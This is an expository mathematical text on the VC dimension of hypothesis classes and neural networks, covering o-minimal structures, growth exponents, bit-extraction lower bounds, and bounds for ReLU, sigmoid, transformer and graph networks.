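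A polynomial bound was a real advance over a proof that the VC dimension is finite, but it is still far larger than W, the number of parameters. For a network with 100 parameters and 10 units, the leading term is 999,000. Later work did more to broaden the method than to tighten the bounds. *On rates of convergence for sample average approximations without smoothness* (2026) restates a theorem by Montaña and Pardo for programs that may evaluate Pfaffian functions as well as do arithmetic. The bound then depends on the running time, the number of Pfaffian evaluations and the length of the Pfaffian chain.

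### O-minimal structures

The same idea extends to sets defined without formulas, provided they never break into infinitely many pieces. Logicians make this precise with a structure, a collection of subsets of the line, the plane and higher-dimensional spaces, whose members they call definable sets. The collection contains every set described by polynomial equations and inequalities, and it is closed under unions, intersections, complements, products and projections that drop one coordinate. The structure is o-minimal (the "o" is for "order") if every definable subset of the line consists of finitely many points and intervals.

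This last condition is only about subsets of the line, but it also constrains definable sets in higher dimensions, because projections and products of definable sets are definable. In particular, if a definable set in the plane is cut into vertical slices, a single bound limits the number of pieces in every slice.

Sine on the whole line cannot belong to an o-minimal structure, because sin x = 0 has infinitely many isolated solutions. Neither can rounding down, because it would make the set of whole numbers definable. Sine on a bounded interval is allowed. It has finitely many zeros there and is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, including the ends of the interval. Having derivatives of every order would not be enough, because the function e^(−1/x²)·sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0, has them but also has infinitely many zeros between 0 and 1. Van den Dries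 and Miller proved that a single o-minimal structure contains the exponential function on the whole line and all analytic functions restricted to bounded boxes.

For a hypothesis class, the restriction has to cover inputs and parameters together. In the class sin(ax), keeping x between 0 and 1 is not enough if a can be any real number, because at x = 1 the values of a with sin(a) = 0 are again an infinite set of separate points. The class becomes definable once a is bounded as well.

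Michael Laskowski proved in 1992 that every definable class in an o-minimal structure has finite VC dimension. The result came from a link between VC dimension and the independence property, which model theorists had defined separately and long studied. A formula has this property if it can pick out every subset of some infinite list of points. A definable class has infinite VC dimension exactly when its formula has the independence property (Marker, 2019, *Model Theory and Machine Learning*).

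The o-minimal case also has a proof by counting regions. For each of N data points, the parameter settings that give the point the label 1 form a definable set. Kratsios and colleagues use the fact that these N sets overlap in at most C·N^W different combinations, where W is the number of parameters and C depends on the class but not on the points. Shattering N points needs 2^N combinations, which is more than C·N^W once N is large enough, so the VC dimension is finite. The exponent W is consistent with a general theorem in Johnson and Laskowski's *Compression schemes, stable definable families, and o-minimal structures* (2009).

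### Every standard feedforward network, and how little that fixes

Kratsios and colleagues applied this to neural networks in May 2026. A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of operations without loops. Compositions of definable functions are definable, so if each operation is definable, the whole network is too, as a function of its inputs and weights together. The network therefore has a finite VC dimension K, even when its weights can be arbitrarily large. This means a finite number of examples is enough to learn it in the distribution-free sense.

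Most of the work is checking the components. ReLUs, pooling (which takes averages or maxima) and normalisation need only polynomials, roots and comparisons. Sigmoid units need the exponential function, and so does attention, which transformers use to compute weighted averages over positions in a text. Many transformers also use sines to encode a word's position. The upper bounds still apply if the frequencies are fixed and the text has a maximum length. If training can change the frequencies, they have to stay within a bounded range. The bounds cover networks that run in a loop only up to a fixed number of rounds.

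These conditions exclude the earlier examples with infinite VC dimension. The activation function that lists all digits in all bases isn't definable, and neither is sine on the whole line. The version of Daniëls and Geerts's graph network that replaces the sine with a small bump uses only definable operations, but it needs graphs of unlimited size to reach infinite VC dimension, and the theorem covers only graphs of a fixed size.

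The theorem does not give the value of K, and definability cannot imply a bound that depends only on W. The classes built from de Bruijn sequences are definable and have one parameter, but their VC dimension can be arbitrarily large. The same holds for sine waves with a frequency between 0 and A, which are definable for every A and shatter about log₂A points between 0 and 1. In both examples, the constant C grows while the number of parameters stays at 1.

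Proving that the VC dimension is finite adds almost nothing for transformers that read text. Kratsios and colleagues take the input to be a sequence of T tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of fixed size. There are only finitely many such sequences, and a class cannot shatter more points than exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and T = 1,000, this bounds the VC dimension by about 10^4,699. The theorem is more informative when the inputs are real numbers, as they are for images or measurements, because there are then infinitely many possible inputs.

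Laskowski's original proof cannot give useful numbers either because, as Karpinski and Macintyre point out in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, it relies on Ramsey's theorem. That theorem guarantees order in any large enough collection, but the collection typically has to be enormous. Kratsios and colleagues expect better estimates from a newer form of o-minimality that assigns each definable set numerical measures of complexity, much like the degree of a polynomial. They conclude from their own result that finite sample complexity is "too coarse to distinguish standard feedforward architectures". Comparing two networks requires bounds that depend on their weights, depth and activation functions.

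## The growth exponent, which the number of parameters does bound

Kratsios and colleagues used the bound C·m^W for the growth function of a definable class with W parameters. C can be enormous, so the bound gives no useful estimate of the VC dimension, but the exponent depends only on the number of parameters. The upper claim is therefore true for a wide range of classes if we apply it to the exponent instead of the VC dimension.

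### How the exponent differs from VC dimension

The growth exponent of a class, usually called its VC density, is the smallest r such that, for every s above r, the growth function is at most a constant times m^s. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it never exceeds the VC dimension. The exponent measures how fast the growth function grows in the long run, whereas the VC dimension measures how long it keeps doubling.

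Half-planes produce at most m² − m + 2 labellings of m points. This gives all 8 possible labellings for three points but only 14 of the 16 for four, so the VC dimension is 3. The growth is quadratic, so the exponent is 2. Aschenbrenner, Dolich and colleagues (2016), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis density in some theories without the independence property, I*, give the corresponding formula for half-spaces in R^d, which have exponent d and VC dimension d + 1. This difference of one has a large effect on the bound. On 100 points, half-planes produce at most 9,902 labellings, whereas the Sauer–Shelah lemma with a VC dimension of 3 allows 166,751.

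The two numbers can be much further apart. The class of all classifiers that return 0 outside a fixed set of 100 points shatters that set, so its VC dimension is 100. But the class has only 2^100 members, so the number of labellings never exceeds 2^100 and the exponent is 0. Every finite class has exponent 0, and adding finitely many classifiers to an infinite class never changes its exponent. Adding these 2^100 classifiers to the half-planes raises the VC dimension from 3 to at least 100 but leaves the exponent at 2.

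Exponents are also easier to control when we combine classes. Suppose one class produces at most C₁m^r labellings of m points and another at most C₂m^s. Then the unions of a classifier from each produce at most C₁C₂m^(r+s), so their exponent is at most r + s. VC dimensions don't always add in this way. For example, unions of k half-spaces in R^d have exponent at most dk, but their VC dimension has the extra factor of log k that Csikós and colleagues found for d ≥ 4.

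### The theorem and its proof

Aschenbrenner and colleagues wanted to bound the exponent using only the number of parameters. They were motivated by the intuition behind the rule of thumb, writing that the complexity of a family "should be governed by the number n of freely choosable parameters".

This intuition is correct in o-minimal structures, where every definable class with W parameters has exponent at most W. Karpinski and Macintyre proved this for o-minimal structures that extend the field of real numbers, and Alex Wilkie (in unpublished work) and Johnson and Laskowski proved it for all of them. Aschenbrenner and colleagues extended it to weakly o-minimal structures, in which a definable subset of the line is a finite union of convex sets that may lack endpoints. For example, in a number system with infinitely large elements, the finite numbers form a convex set, but no element marks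 where it ends.

*Metric Entropy estimation using o-minimality Theory* (2015) points out that the theorem covers formulas with exponentials, so it applies to sigmoid networks. A sigmoid network with 100 parameters has a growth exponent of at most 100, far below Karpinski and Macintyre's bound on its VC dimension.

The proof removes one parameter at a time. Half-planes are an example. Suppose the classifier returns 1 for points on or above the line y = ax + b, and there are m data points. We slide the line upwards, without turning it, until it touches a data point, which changes no labels. If the line never touches one, all the labels are 0. There are at most m choices for the point it touches. We then turn the line about that point. A label can change only when the line meets another data point, which happens at no more than m − 1 slopes, so these slopes and the gaps between them give at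 most 2m − 1 labellings. Counting all m points and the all-0 case, there are at most m(2m − 1) + 1 labellings, which is of order m².

In general, we fix all the parameters except one. For each data point, the values of the remaining parameter that give the label 1 form at most N intervals, and o-minimality guarantees that the same N works for every data point and every setting of the other parameters. We increase the free parameter until it reaches the next endpoint of any of these intervals. That endpoint is one of at most 2N belonging to one of the m data points. Once we know which one it is, we can work out every label by comparing the other endpoints with it. The label may change exactly at the endpoint, so we also record whether the parameter started there or below it. This replaces the free parameter with a choice among a constant times m options. Doing this for all W parameters gives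 a constant times m^W labellings. The constant gains a factor at every step, so it can become very large.

No general bound on the growth exponent can be lower than W. A classifier that returns 1 at the points y₁, …, y_W and 0 everywhere else has W parameters, and it can pick out any nonempty set of up to W points from m data points. There are on the order of m^W such sets.

A corollary in *Definable compactness in o-minimal structures* (2024) shows that if the parameters are confined to a definable set, the dimension of that set can replace the number of coordinates in the bound. For example, we can rescale the d + 1 coefficients of a half-space so that they lie on a d-dimensional sphere, which gives an exponent of at most d. In some small geometric classes, the VC dimension exceeds the number of parameters, but the exponent does not. Rotated rectangles have VC dimension 7 but five parameters,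 so their exponent is at most 5. Unions of three lines have VC dimension 9 but six parameters, so their exponent is at most 6.

### Exponents above and below the number of parameters

A finite VC dimension does not guarantee that the exponent is at most W. Günaydın and Nayir (2024), in *VC-Density in Pairs of Ordered Vector Spaces*, give a counterexample with one parameter, a. For the real and rational numbers, the classifier returns 1 if a ≤ x < a + 1 or if x − a is rational.

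The data points 0, √2, 2√2 and so on are more than 1 apart and differ by irrational numbers. For any two of them, p and q, there is a number a slightly below p such that q − a is rational, because every interval contains rational numbers. The interval from a to a + 1 then contains p and no other data point, and q is the only data point at a rational distance from a. One parameter can therefore pick out every pair, so the exponent is at least 2. A single number a can meet both conditions because changing finitely many of its digits moves the interval but does not affect which numbers are at a rational distance from a.

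Günaydın and Nayir proved that the exponent is at most 2W in this setting and that it can reach 2W for every W. Nayir and Özsahakyan (2026), in *VC-Density in Divisible Oriented Abelian Groups and Their Pairs*, found the same doubling for groups whose elements are arranged in a circle. The example needs addition, because Aschenbrenner and colleagues showed that the exponent is again at most W if formulas can compare real numbers and test whether they are rational but cannot add them.

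The right bound is less clear for the p-adic numbers, where two whole numbers are close when a high power of the prime p divides their difference. Aschenbrenner and colleagues proved that the exponent is at most 2W − 1, but they did not know whether this is the best possible bound. With two parameters, the bound is 3, but the general example only reaches 2. The p-adic numbers have no order that would supply a next endpoint, and the proof uses two data points for each parameter after the first. A 2022 paper, *Around definable types in p-adically closed fields*, still relies on 2W − 1. *Combinatorial Bounds in Distal Structures* (2021) reports Anton Bobkov's result that the bound drops to W for a more limited, linear language.

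In *VC Density of Definable Families over Valued Fields*, Basu and Patel proved the bound W for algebraically closed valued fields, a related kind of number system. The earlier bound there was 2W and covered only some cases. Their proof counts connected pieces, as Warren's does, but they say it does not yet work for the p-adic numbers.

The exponent can also be well below W, and it need not be a whole number. In an example from Aschenbrenner and colleagues, each input is a pair of real numbers (s, t), which represents both the point (s, t) and the line y = sx + t. A point and a line through it define a classifier, which returns 1 only at the two inputs that represent them. The classifier has four parameters related by one equation, so it has three degrees of freedom. The number of labellings of m inputs depends on how many pairs of a point and a line through it can occur among m points and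 m lines. By the Szemerédi–Trotter theorem, there are at most a constant times m^(4/3) such pairs, and suitable grids reach that order, so the exponent is 4/3.

A growth function doesn't have to be of the order of a power of m. If each classifier picks out three points of the plane that form a 60° angle, the growth function is of order m² log m. The exponent is 2, although no constant multiple of m² is an upper bound.

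### What the constant can hide

A bound on the exponent limits the VC dimension only if we also know the constant. If the growth function is at most C·m^W and the class shatters v points, then 2^v ≤ C·v^W, and so

v ≤ log₂C + W·log₂v.

When C is moderate, this makes v at most of order W log W. Driemel and colleagues state that the exponent and the VC dimension agree up to a logarithmic factor. Their statement is false without such a limit on C, because the class with exponent 0 and VC dimension 100 is a counterexample.

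The classes that Goldberg and Jerrum built from de Bruijn sequences have one parameter, so their exponent is at most 1. To shatter v points, such a class uses a sequence with 2^(v−1) ones. Each of m data points gets the label 1 for only 2^(v−1) values of the parameter, so the class produces at most m·2^(v−1) + 1 labellings. This is linear in m, but if v is 1,000, the slope is 2^999. The bound then rules out shattering only when m is at least 1,009. In the inequality above, log₂C is about 999, and the term that contains the number of parameters is only about 10.

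With fewer than 1,000 data points, we can't use the exponent of 1 to infer which labellings this class can fit. A small exponent also doesn't reduce the number of examples that a learner needs in the worst case. The lower bound by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues depends on the VC dimension, so learning this one-parameter class to within error ε still takes on the order of 1,000/ε examples. The theorem therefore supports the upper claim only as a statement about long-run growth.

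The de Bruijn formula has to be very long, because it contains a factor for every 1 in the sequence. Nguyen and Pak (2017), in *VC-Dimension of Short Presburger Formulas*, showed that a formula with few parameters can have a large VC dimension even when the number of variables and inequalities is also limited. Presburger formulas are about whole numbers and use addition, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". They are outside the o-minimal theory, but Aschenbrenner and colleagues proved that their growth exponent is also at most the number of parameters.

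For every d, Nguyen and Pak constructed a Presburger formula with one input x, one whole-number parameter y, eight other variables and 18 inequalities. Its exponent is at most 1, but it shatters the points 1, 2, …, d. As d increases, only the constants in the formula get longer.

The construction again stores a table of labels and uses the parameter to select where to read it. The table lists all 2^d labellings in consecutive blocks of d entries, and T is the set of positions that contain a 1. The classifier returns 1 when x + dy is in T, so y selects the block. For d = 2, the table is 11, 01, 10, 00 and T = {1, 2, 4, 5}. With y = 1, the classifier looks up positions 3 and 4, which contain the labels 0 and 1.

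A short formula has to describe this table without listing it. The labellings are in binary order, so the blocks with a 1 in a given place follow a regular pattern. Nguyen and Pak use this pattern to reduce T to d arithmetic progressions, which are sequences with a constant step. They then encode the start and end of every progression in a single fraction, using the successive approximations given by its continued fraction. The whole formula is on the order of d² bits long, so its VC dimension is at least on the order of the square root of its length.

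They also proved, in the other direction, that if the total number of variables is fixed, the VC dimension is at most a polynomial in the length of the formula. That total has to include the auxiliary variables, even though they are not used to choose a classifier. With one input, one parameter and no limit on the number of auxiliary variables, a formula whose length is proportional to ℓ can have a VC dimension of at least 2^(2^ℓ), while its exponent is still at most 1.

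## Neural networks: how VC dimension depends on weights, depth and activation

In the Presburger examples, the VC dimension grows while the number of parameters stays the same, because the rest of the formula gets longer. A neural network is also a formula, and adding layers makes it longer. Its VC dimension therefore depends on its depth and activation function as well as the number of weights.

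In a feedforward network, each unit applies the activation function to the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. W is the total number of weights, including biases, so a unit with k inputs contributes k + 1. U is the number of units, and the depth L is the number of layers. The network returns 1 or 0 depending on the sign of its final output.

The table gives the known bounds, leaving out constant factors.

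| Activation function | Some networks reach at least | No network exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | W | W |
| Threshold | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU | WL log(W/L) | WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial | WL log(W/L) | WL² + WL log W |
| Sigmoid | W² | W⁴ |

The middle column describes the networks with the largest VC dimension for a given W and L. Other networks with the same W and L can have a much smaller VC dimension, for instance if many of their weights are redundant.

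### Linear and threshold units

A network of linear units computes a single half-space, so with d inputs its VC dimension is at most d + 1. A network that uses all d inputs has at least d + 1 weights, so its VC dimension never exceeds the number of weights, W.

A threshold unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. We can bound the VC dimension of a threshold network by counting labellings one unit at a time. The first unit, with n₁ weights, is a half-space, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it produces at most (em)^n₁ output patterns on m data points. For each of these patterns, the next unit also receives m fixed inputs, so with n₂ weights it produces at most (em)^n₂ patterns. Multiplying these bounds over all the units gives at most (em)^W labellings, where W is the total number of weights. Shattering the points requires 2^m labellings, so m is at most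 of order W log W. With 1,000 weights, this argument rules out shattering 15,400 points.

Thomas Cover proved in 1968 that the VC dimension of a threshold network with W weights is at most of order W log W, as did Eric Baum and David Haussler in 1989. Wolfgang Maass later constructed threshold networks that reach this order, so the logarithm is necessary. Depth does not appear in the bound because each unit outputs only one bit for each data point, and later units depend on the earlier weights only through those bits.

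Training by gradient descent needs units with continuous outputs, and Maass listed as an open problem whether networks of such units could have a VC dimension of order W², where W is the number of weights. Goldberg and Jerrum had already proved an upper bound of that order for piecewise polynomial activation functions. In *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, Koiran and Sontag showed that some networks with continuous outputs do have a VC dimension of order W².

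### Bit extraction, step by step

Koiran and Sontag's construction mixes linear and threshold units. Its inputs are pairs (x, y) of whole numbers from 1 to n, and it shatters the set of all n² pairs. The labels are stored in n numbers w₁, …, w_n between 0 and 1, each with n binary digits. The label of (x, y) is digit x of w_y. We can choose all n² digits freely, so we can produce any labelling of the pairs. The network finds the right digit in three stages.

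1. The selector finds w_y. It has n − 1 threshold units, one for each z from 2 to n, and unit z outputs 1 if y is at least z. A linear unit starts from w₁ and adds w_z − w_{z−1} for every threshold unit that outputs 1. When y = 3, the total is w₁ + (w₂ − w₁) + (w₃ − w₂) = w₃. The selector has 3n − 2 weights.

2. The reader splits w_y into its digits. A threshold unit tests whether the number is at least 1/2, which gives the first digit. A linear unit then doubles the number and subtracts that digit, which leaves a number made of the remaining digits. Suppose w_y is 0.101 in binary, or 0.625. The first digit is 1 and the remainder is 0.25, so the second digit is 0. Doubling gives 0.5, so the third digit is 1. Reading all n digits takes 4n weights.

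3. The last stage picks out digit x. It works like the selector, except that the digits are now outputs of other units, and a unit cannot multiply two of its inputs together. But both factors are 0 or 1, so a threshold unit can compute their product by testing whether their sum is at least 1.5. This stage has 12n − 11 weights.

The network has 19n − 13 weights, not counting biases that are always 0, and shatters n² points. For n = 100, that is 1,887 weights and 10,000 points. From n = 19 onwards, the network shatters more points than it has weights. Since the number of weights W grows only linearly in n, the VC dimension is at least of order W².

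Only the n weights of the selector's linear unit depend on the labelling. For n = 100, these weights hold all 10,000 labels, at 100 binary digits per weight, and the other 1,787 weights are the same for every labelling. The construction therefore stays within the limit of bW for weights with b bits, but the precision b must grow with the network.

A variant takes 2d binary inputs, uses two linear units to convert the first half into x and the second half into y, and then proceeds as before with n = 2^d. Twenty binary inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a network with about 19,500 weights can label these combinations in every possible way.

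Koiran and Sontag call the quadratic growth "somewhat surprising", because neither kind of unit can achieve it alone. Linear units can pass on all the digits of a number but cannot compare it with a threshold, so a network of them can only separate inputs with a half-space. Threshold units can make that comparison, but each outputs a single bit, from which later units cannot extract another digit of the number. In the digit reader, the threshold unit extracts one digit and the linear unit keeps the others for later.

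A sigmoid unit is close to a step when its weights are large and close to a straight line when they are tiny, so a network of sigmoid units can imitate one that mixes step and linear units. On any finite set of inputs, it can produce the same labels as Koiran and Sontag's network with at most twice as many weights. The same argument works for any activation function that has different limits at minus and plus infinity and a nonzero slope somewhere.

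They also extended the result to almost every activation function made of finitely many smooth pieces. The exceptions are piecewise constant functions, straight lines, and functions that follow a straight line except at finitely many points. For the last group they proved only that the largest VC dimension is between order W log W and order W².

### Why depth multiplies the number of weights

The part of Koiran and Sontag's network that reads the stored numbers needs new layers for every digit, so the depth grows in proportion to n, and therefore to W. If we limit the depth to L, we can read only about L digits from each stored number, which suggests a VC dimension of about WL instead of W². Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir proved a lower bound of this order in 1998.

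Bartlett and colleagues later improved the lower bound for ReLU networks by using a network that reads r binary digits of a stored number at a time. They divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal intervals and use a small group of ReLUs to test each interval. The interval containing the stored number determines its first r digits. The part of the network that does this has five layers for any r, but its number of weights grows a little faster than 2^r.

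For example, we can shatter a million points by storing 10,000 numbers with 100 digits each. Reading one digit at a time takes 503 layers and 13,202 parameters, while reading five at a time takes 103 layers and 20,882 parameters. With the best choice of r, the number of digits read at a time, the VC dimension is of order WL log(W/L) for W parameters and L layers.

Bit extraction can improve on this by at most a constant factor. As a number runs through all the values with m binary digits, its last digit changes 2^m − 1 times, so the output of a ReLU network that extracts this digit must change as often. But Bartlett and colleagues show that the output of a ReLU network with one input has at most about (W/L)^L straight pieces, apart from a constant factor in the base. So m is at most of order L log(W/L), and a network can store at most W such numbers.

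Bartlett and colleagues prove the upper bound by counting regions of parameter space for m data points, one layer at a time. For each data point, the total input to a first-layer unit is a linear function of the weights, and the ReLU is on where this total is positive and off elsewhere. The boundaries where these totals equal zero cut the parameter space into regions, and within a region no first-layer unit switches on or off for any data point.

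Within one region, the output of a first-layer unit is its total if it is on and 0 if it is off. In both cases the output is a polynomial in the weights. The next layer multiplies it by further weights, so the totals there are polynomials of degree at most 2, whose boundaries cut each region into smaller ones. In layer i, the totals are polynomials of degree at most i in the weights of layers 1 to i. If there are Wᵢ such weights and kᵢ units in layer i, Warren's bound says that this layer multiplies the number of regions by at most

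2(2e·m·kᵢ·i/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ.

Multiplying these factors over all layers gives an exponent of W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L. A weight in the first layer counts L times in this sum because it affects the boundaries in every layer, while a weight in the last layer counts once. The sum is at most WL, so the VC dimension is at most of order WL log W.

For threshold networks, the same proof gives a bound without the factor of L. Within a region, every threshold unit has a constant output of 0 or 1 for each data point, so the boundaries in the next layer depend only on that layer's own weights, and each weight is counted once.

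Bartlett and colleagues call the sum divided by W the effective depth. It is close to L if most of the weights are near the input, and close to 1 if most are near the output. The lower bound is consistent with early weights mattering more, because bit extraction stores its long numbers in the first layer.

A ReLU network with 100 inputs, ten hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 101,101 parameters and an effective depth of 6.5. By the full bound, constants included, its VC dimension is at most about 13 million. A network with the same inputs and a single hidden layer of 991 units has nearly as many parameters, 101,083, but an effective depth of 2, which lowers the bound to about 3.4 million. These are upper limits, and the true values could be much lower.

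To compare the largest VC dimensions that ReLU networks can reach, we also need the lower bound. The next table makes this comparison for networks with a million weights, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors. Those constants could change every entry considerably, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Weights W | Layers L | WL log(W/L) | WL log W |
|---|---|---|---|
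| 1,000,000 | 5 | 88 million | 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 714 million | 997 million |

Making the network ten times as deep with the same number of weights multiplies both bounds by between eight and ten. In practice, L is far smaller than W, so the two bounds have the same order. Ng's phrase "roughly linear in the number of parameters" therefore describes the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks well at a fixed depth, apart from a logarithmic factor, but not when depth also grows.

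Bartlett and colleagues also proved a bound of order WU, where U is the number of units. Each ReLU is either on or off, so the number of polynomial tests needed in a formula that covers all the cases grows exponentially with U. Goldberg and Jerrum's bound for formulas contains only the logarithm of this number, which is of order U. The WU bound is the best possible in terms of W and U, because ReLU networks that read one digit at a time reach it.

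For other piecewise polynomial activation functions, the degrees grow faster. If each unit squares its total when it is positive, the degree at least doubles with every layer, so it is exponential in L after L layers. Warren's bound depends on the logarithm of the degree, so each layer's contribution gains a factor of about L, which gives the term WL². It is unclear whether any network needs that extra factor. The best lower bound is the one for ReLU networks, and Bartlett and colleagues expect closing the gap to require a technique other than bit extraction.

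### The gap for sigmoid networks

The gap between the bounds is much wider for sigmoid networks. Bit extraction gives a lower bound of order W², and Karpinski and Macintyre proved an upper bound of order W⁴. Ignoring constants, the VC dimension of a network with 1,000 weights could therefore be anywhere from a million to a trillion.

The gap still appears to be open in late 2026. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) uses Karpinski and Macintyre's result as the general upper bound. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) suggests that sigmoids and similar functions have larger bounds than simpler activation functions probably because of the limits of current mathematics. If so, the true value may be nearer to W², but nobody has proved this.

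Some special cases are much better understood. For a sigmoid network with one hidden layer of s units in which only the biases can change, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* shows that the VC dimension is at most of order s log s. A unit with bias b outputs 1/(1 + Bc), where B = e^(−b) and c depends on the data point and the fixed weights. If we treat B as the parameter instead of b, multiplying out the denominators turns the condition for label 1 into a polynomial inequality of degree at most about s, so the bound of order W log D for polynomials applies.

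The weights can change too if the inputs are whole numbers of limited size. In that case e^(−wx) is the x-th power of e^(−w), so the condition is again a polynomial inequality in the new parameters. For two-layer sigmoid networks with such inputs, Huang and Li give upper and lower bounds proportional to W, up to logarithmic factors. With real inputs, their lower bound is W log W, and the upper bound is the square of the product of W and the width. The wide gap therefore comes from allowing real inputs, since the exponents then need not be whole numbers.

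### Recurrent networks and transformers

Networks that process sequences use the same weights at every position, so a longer input requires more computation but no more parameters. The VC dimension can still grow with the length of the input.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time, applying the same w weights at each step. For a sequence of length T, it is equivalent to a feedforward network with T copies of the same layers. *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* (2023) gives the known bounds on the VC dimension of recurrent sigmoid networks, which are at least order wT and at most order w⁴T². The upper bound is by Koiran and Sontag (1998). In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026), Dooley, Yang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, closing such gaps is still an open problem.

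Adding random noise greatly changes the dependence on T. According to *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning*, noisy recurrent networks need about w·log(T/σ) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where σ is the amount of noise. We would expect this if the large values without noise come from information in the late digits of real numbers, since noise makes those digits unreadable.

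In a transformer's attention layers, each position scores the positions it can attend to and averages their contents, using weights based on the scores. Standard transformers use softmax, which turns scores into weights with exponentials. In hard attention, a simplified version that theorists often study, each position uses only the content of the highest-scoring position, or the average if several tie.

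*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves an upper bound of order LW log(TW) and a lower bound of order LW log(TW/L) on the VC dimension of hard-attention transformers with ReLU units, where T is the input length. These are the bounds for ReLU networks with T as an extra factor inside the logarithm.

The upper bound again comes from counting regions layer by layer. A hard-attention layer compares scores. Once we know the result of every comparison and which ReLUs are on, the output is a polynomial in the weights. For each data point, a layer with order W attention heads makes at most order WT³ comparisons, because each of the T positions may compare every pair of positions. Taking the logarithm turns T³ into 3 log T, so the sequence length T has little effect on the bound.

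The lower bound uses bit extraction, but puts most of the table of labels in the input. Let B = ⌊log₂(T − 1)⌋. The positions of the input hold all 2^B patterns of B labels, and the parameters store the address of the pattern that each group of B data points should get. If the stored address is r, the transformer gives position t the score 2rt − t², which is highest when t is the whole number nearest to r, so attention selects the right pattern. The ReLU units then shift the stored number to bring the next address to the front, so one parameter can hold a separate address for each of the L layers.

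With on the order of W such parameters, L layers and B labels per lookup, the transformer shatters on the order of WLB points. A ReLU network that reads B digits at once needs about 2^B groups of units to test the intervals. The transformer uses the input positions to test them instead, which adds no parameters. When T is 1,025, each lookup supplies 10 labels. Making the input about a thousand times as long, with T = 1,048,577, only doubles this to 20.

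Yang and colleagues show that when a transformer writes out its reasoning, the number of training examples it needs does not grow in proportion to the length of that reasoning, provided the training data include every intermediate token. This holds even though the whole network runs again for every new token. With T′ generated tokens, order LW log((T + T′)W) examples are enough for a fixed accuracy, as long as the vocabulary is not too large. The learner only has to choose weights that reproduce every token in the training examples, and in the worst case no other learner can do much better.

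These results do not carry over to softmax attention, because of its exponentials. Dooley and colleagues proved that softmax transformers with a fixed architecture, and so a fixed number of weights, have VC dimension at most of order n⁴ on inputs of length n. This adds a growth rate to the result by Kratsios and colleagues that the VC dimension is finite at each length. For n = 1,000, the bound is 10^12 times a constant that depends on the architecture, far below the bound from counting all texts of that length.

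The fourth power comes from the method of Karpinski and Macintyre, in which the bound grows with the square of the number of exponentials. Attention computes an exponential for each pair of positions, so the number of exponentials is of order n². The ReLUs have little effect on the result because Dooley and colleagues replace them with a list of cases, each specifying which ReLUs are on, and the logarithm of the number of cases is only of order n.

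Their lower bound, of order n, comes from a transformer for strings of 0s and 1s whose answer depends only on how many 1s the string contains. It can give each possible count any label, so it shatters a set with one string for each count. But it changes the labels by changing the numbers that encode the positions, one for each position, so the number of adjustable values also grows with n. The example therefore doesn't show that a fixed number of parameters can give a VC dimension of order n.

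Dooley and colleagues use the same tools to bound how far into a number's binary digits a transformer can read. Suppose one of the transformer's inputs is a real number between 0 and 1, and it has to return binary digit b of that number. As the number increases from 0 to 1, the correct answer is 1 on 2^(b−1) separate intervals. A fixed softmax transformer can return 1 on at most 2^(c·n⁴) separate intervals, for some constant c, so b can be at most of order n⁴. The bound does not cover transformers that can round numbers exactly. Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem for programs also fails when exact rounding is allowed.

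Part of the input can also play the role of the parameters. A trained transformer's weights are fixed, but we can vary one part of its input and ask how many settings of the rest can be labeled in every possible way. For example, one trained single-layer transformer takes n − 1 bits followed by a position and returns the bit at that position. Changing the bits can give the n − 1 positions any combination of labels. Dooley and colleagues prove an upper bound of order n⁶ on the number of settings that can be shattered this way. This bound doesn't help for text, because counting the possible inputs already gives an upper bound of n times the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

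### Graph networks

Graph neural networks apply the same weights at every vertex, so the number of vertices N plays the same role as the length of a sequence. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* gives an upper bound on the VC dimension of order p⁴N² for networks with p parameters and tanh, sigmoid or arctan units. For piecewise polynomial units, the bound is of order p log(Cp) + p log N, where C is the largest number of colours in a graph. A standard procedure assigns these colours, giving two vertices different colours when the procedure can distinguish their surroundings.

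In Daniëls and Geerts's construction with a piecewise linear bump, shattering b graphs takes graphs with roughly N = 4^b vertices. The parameter therefore stores about ½ log₂N labels, which agrees with the logarithmic growth in the upper bound.

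## Shattering one chosen set of points versus fitting every set

Koiran and Sontag's network with 1,887 weights shatters 10,000 points, but those points form a grid of whole-number pairs, which suits a network that looks up digits by position. The definition of VC dimension requires only one shattered set. Someone who already has 10,000 data points needs to know that the network can fit them wherever they lie. The number of parameters this takes depends on which arrangements of points we allow and how close together the points can be.

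### Popper's dimension

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a measure of this stricter kind in *Logik der Forschung* (1934), decades before VC dimension. He held that observations must be able to falsify a scientific theory, and he wanted to compare theories by how few observations that could take. A theory has dimension d if no set of d observations can falsify it but some set of d + 1 can. Popper equated simplicity with falsifiability, so he considered a theory of lower dimension simpler. For a family of curves, he took the dimension to depend on the number of freely adjustable parameters, an idea similar to the later rule of thumb about VC dimension. A circle has three parameters and an ellipse has five, so circles are the simpler hypothesis.

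Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) compared Popper's dimension with the VC dimension in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*. The Popper dimension of a class is one less than the size of the smallest set that the class fails to shatter, while the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that it shatters. No two distinct points can falsify the theory that some half-plane contains all the points labelled 1 and none of those labelled 0, but three points on a line with the labels 1, 0, 1 do, so its Popper dimension is 2. For half-spaces in R^d the Popper dimension is still 2, while the VC dimension is d + 1.

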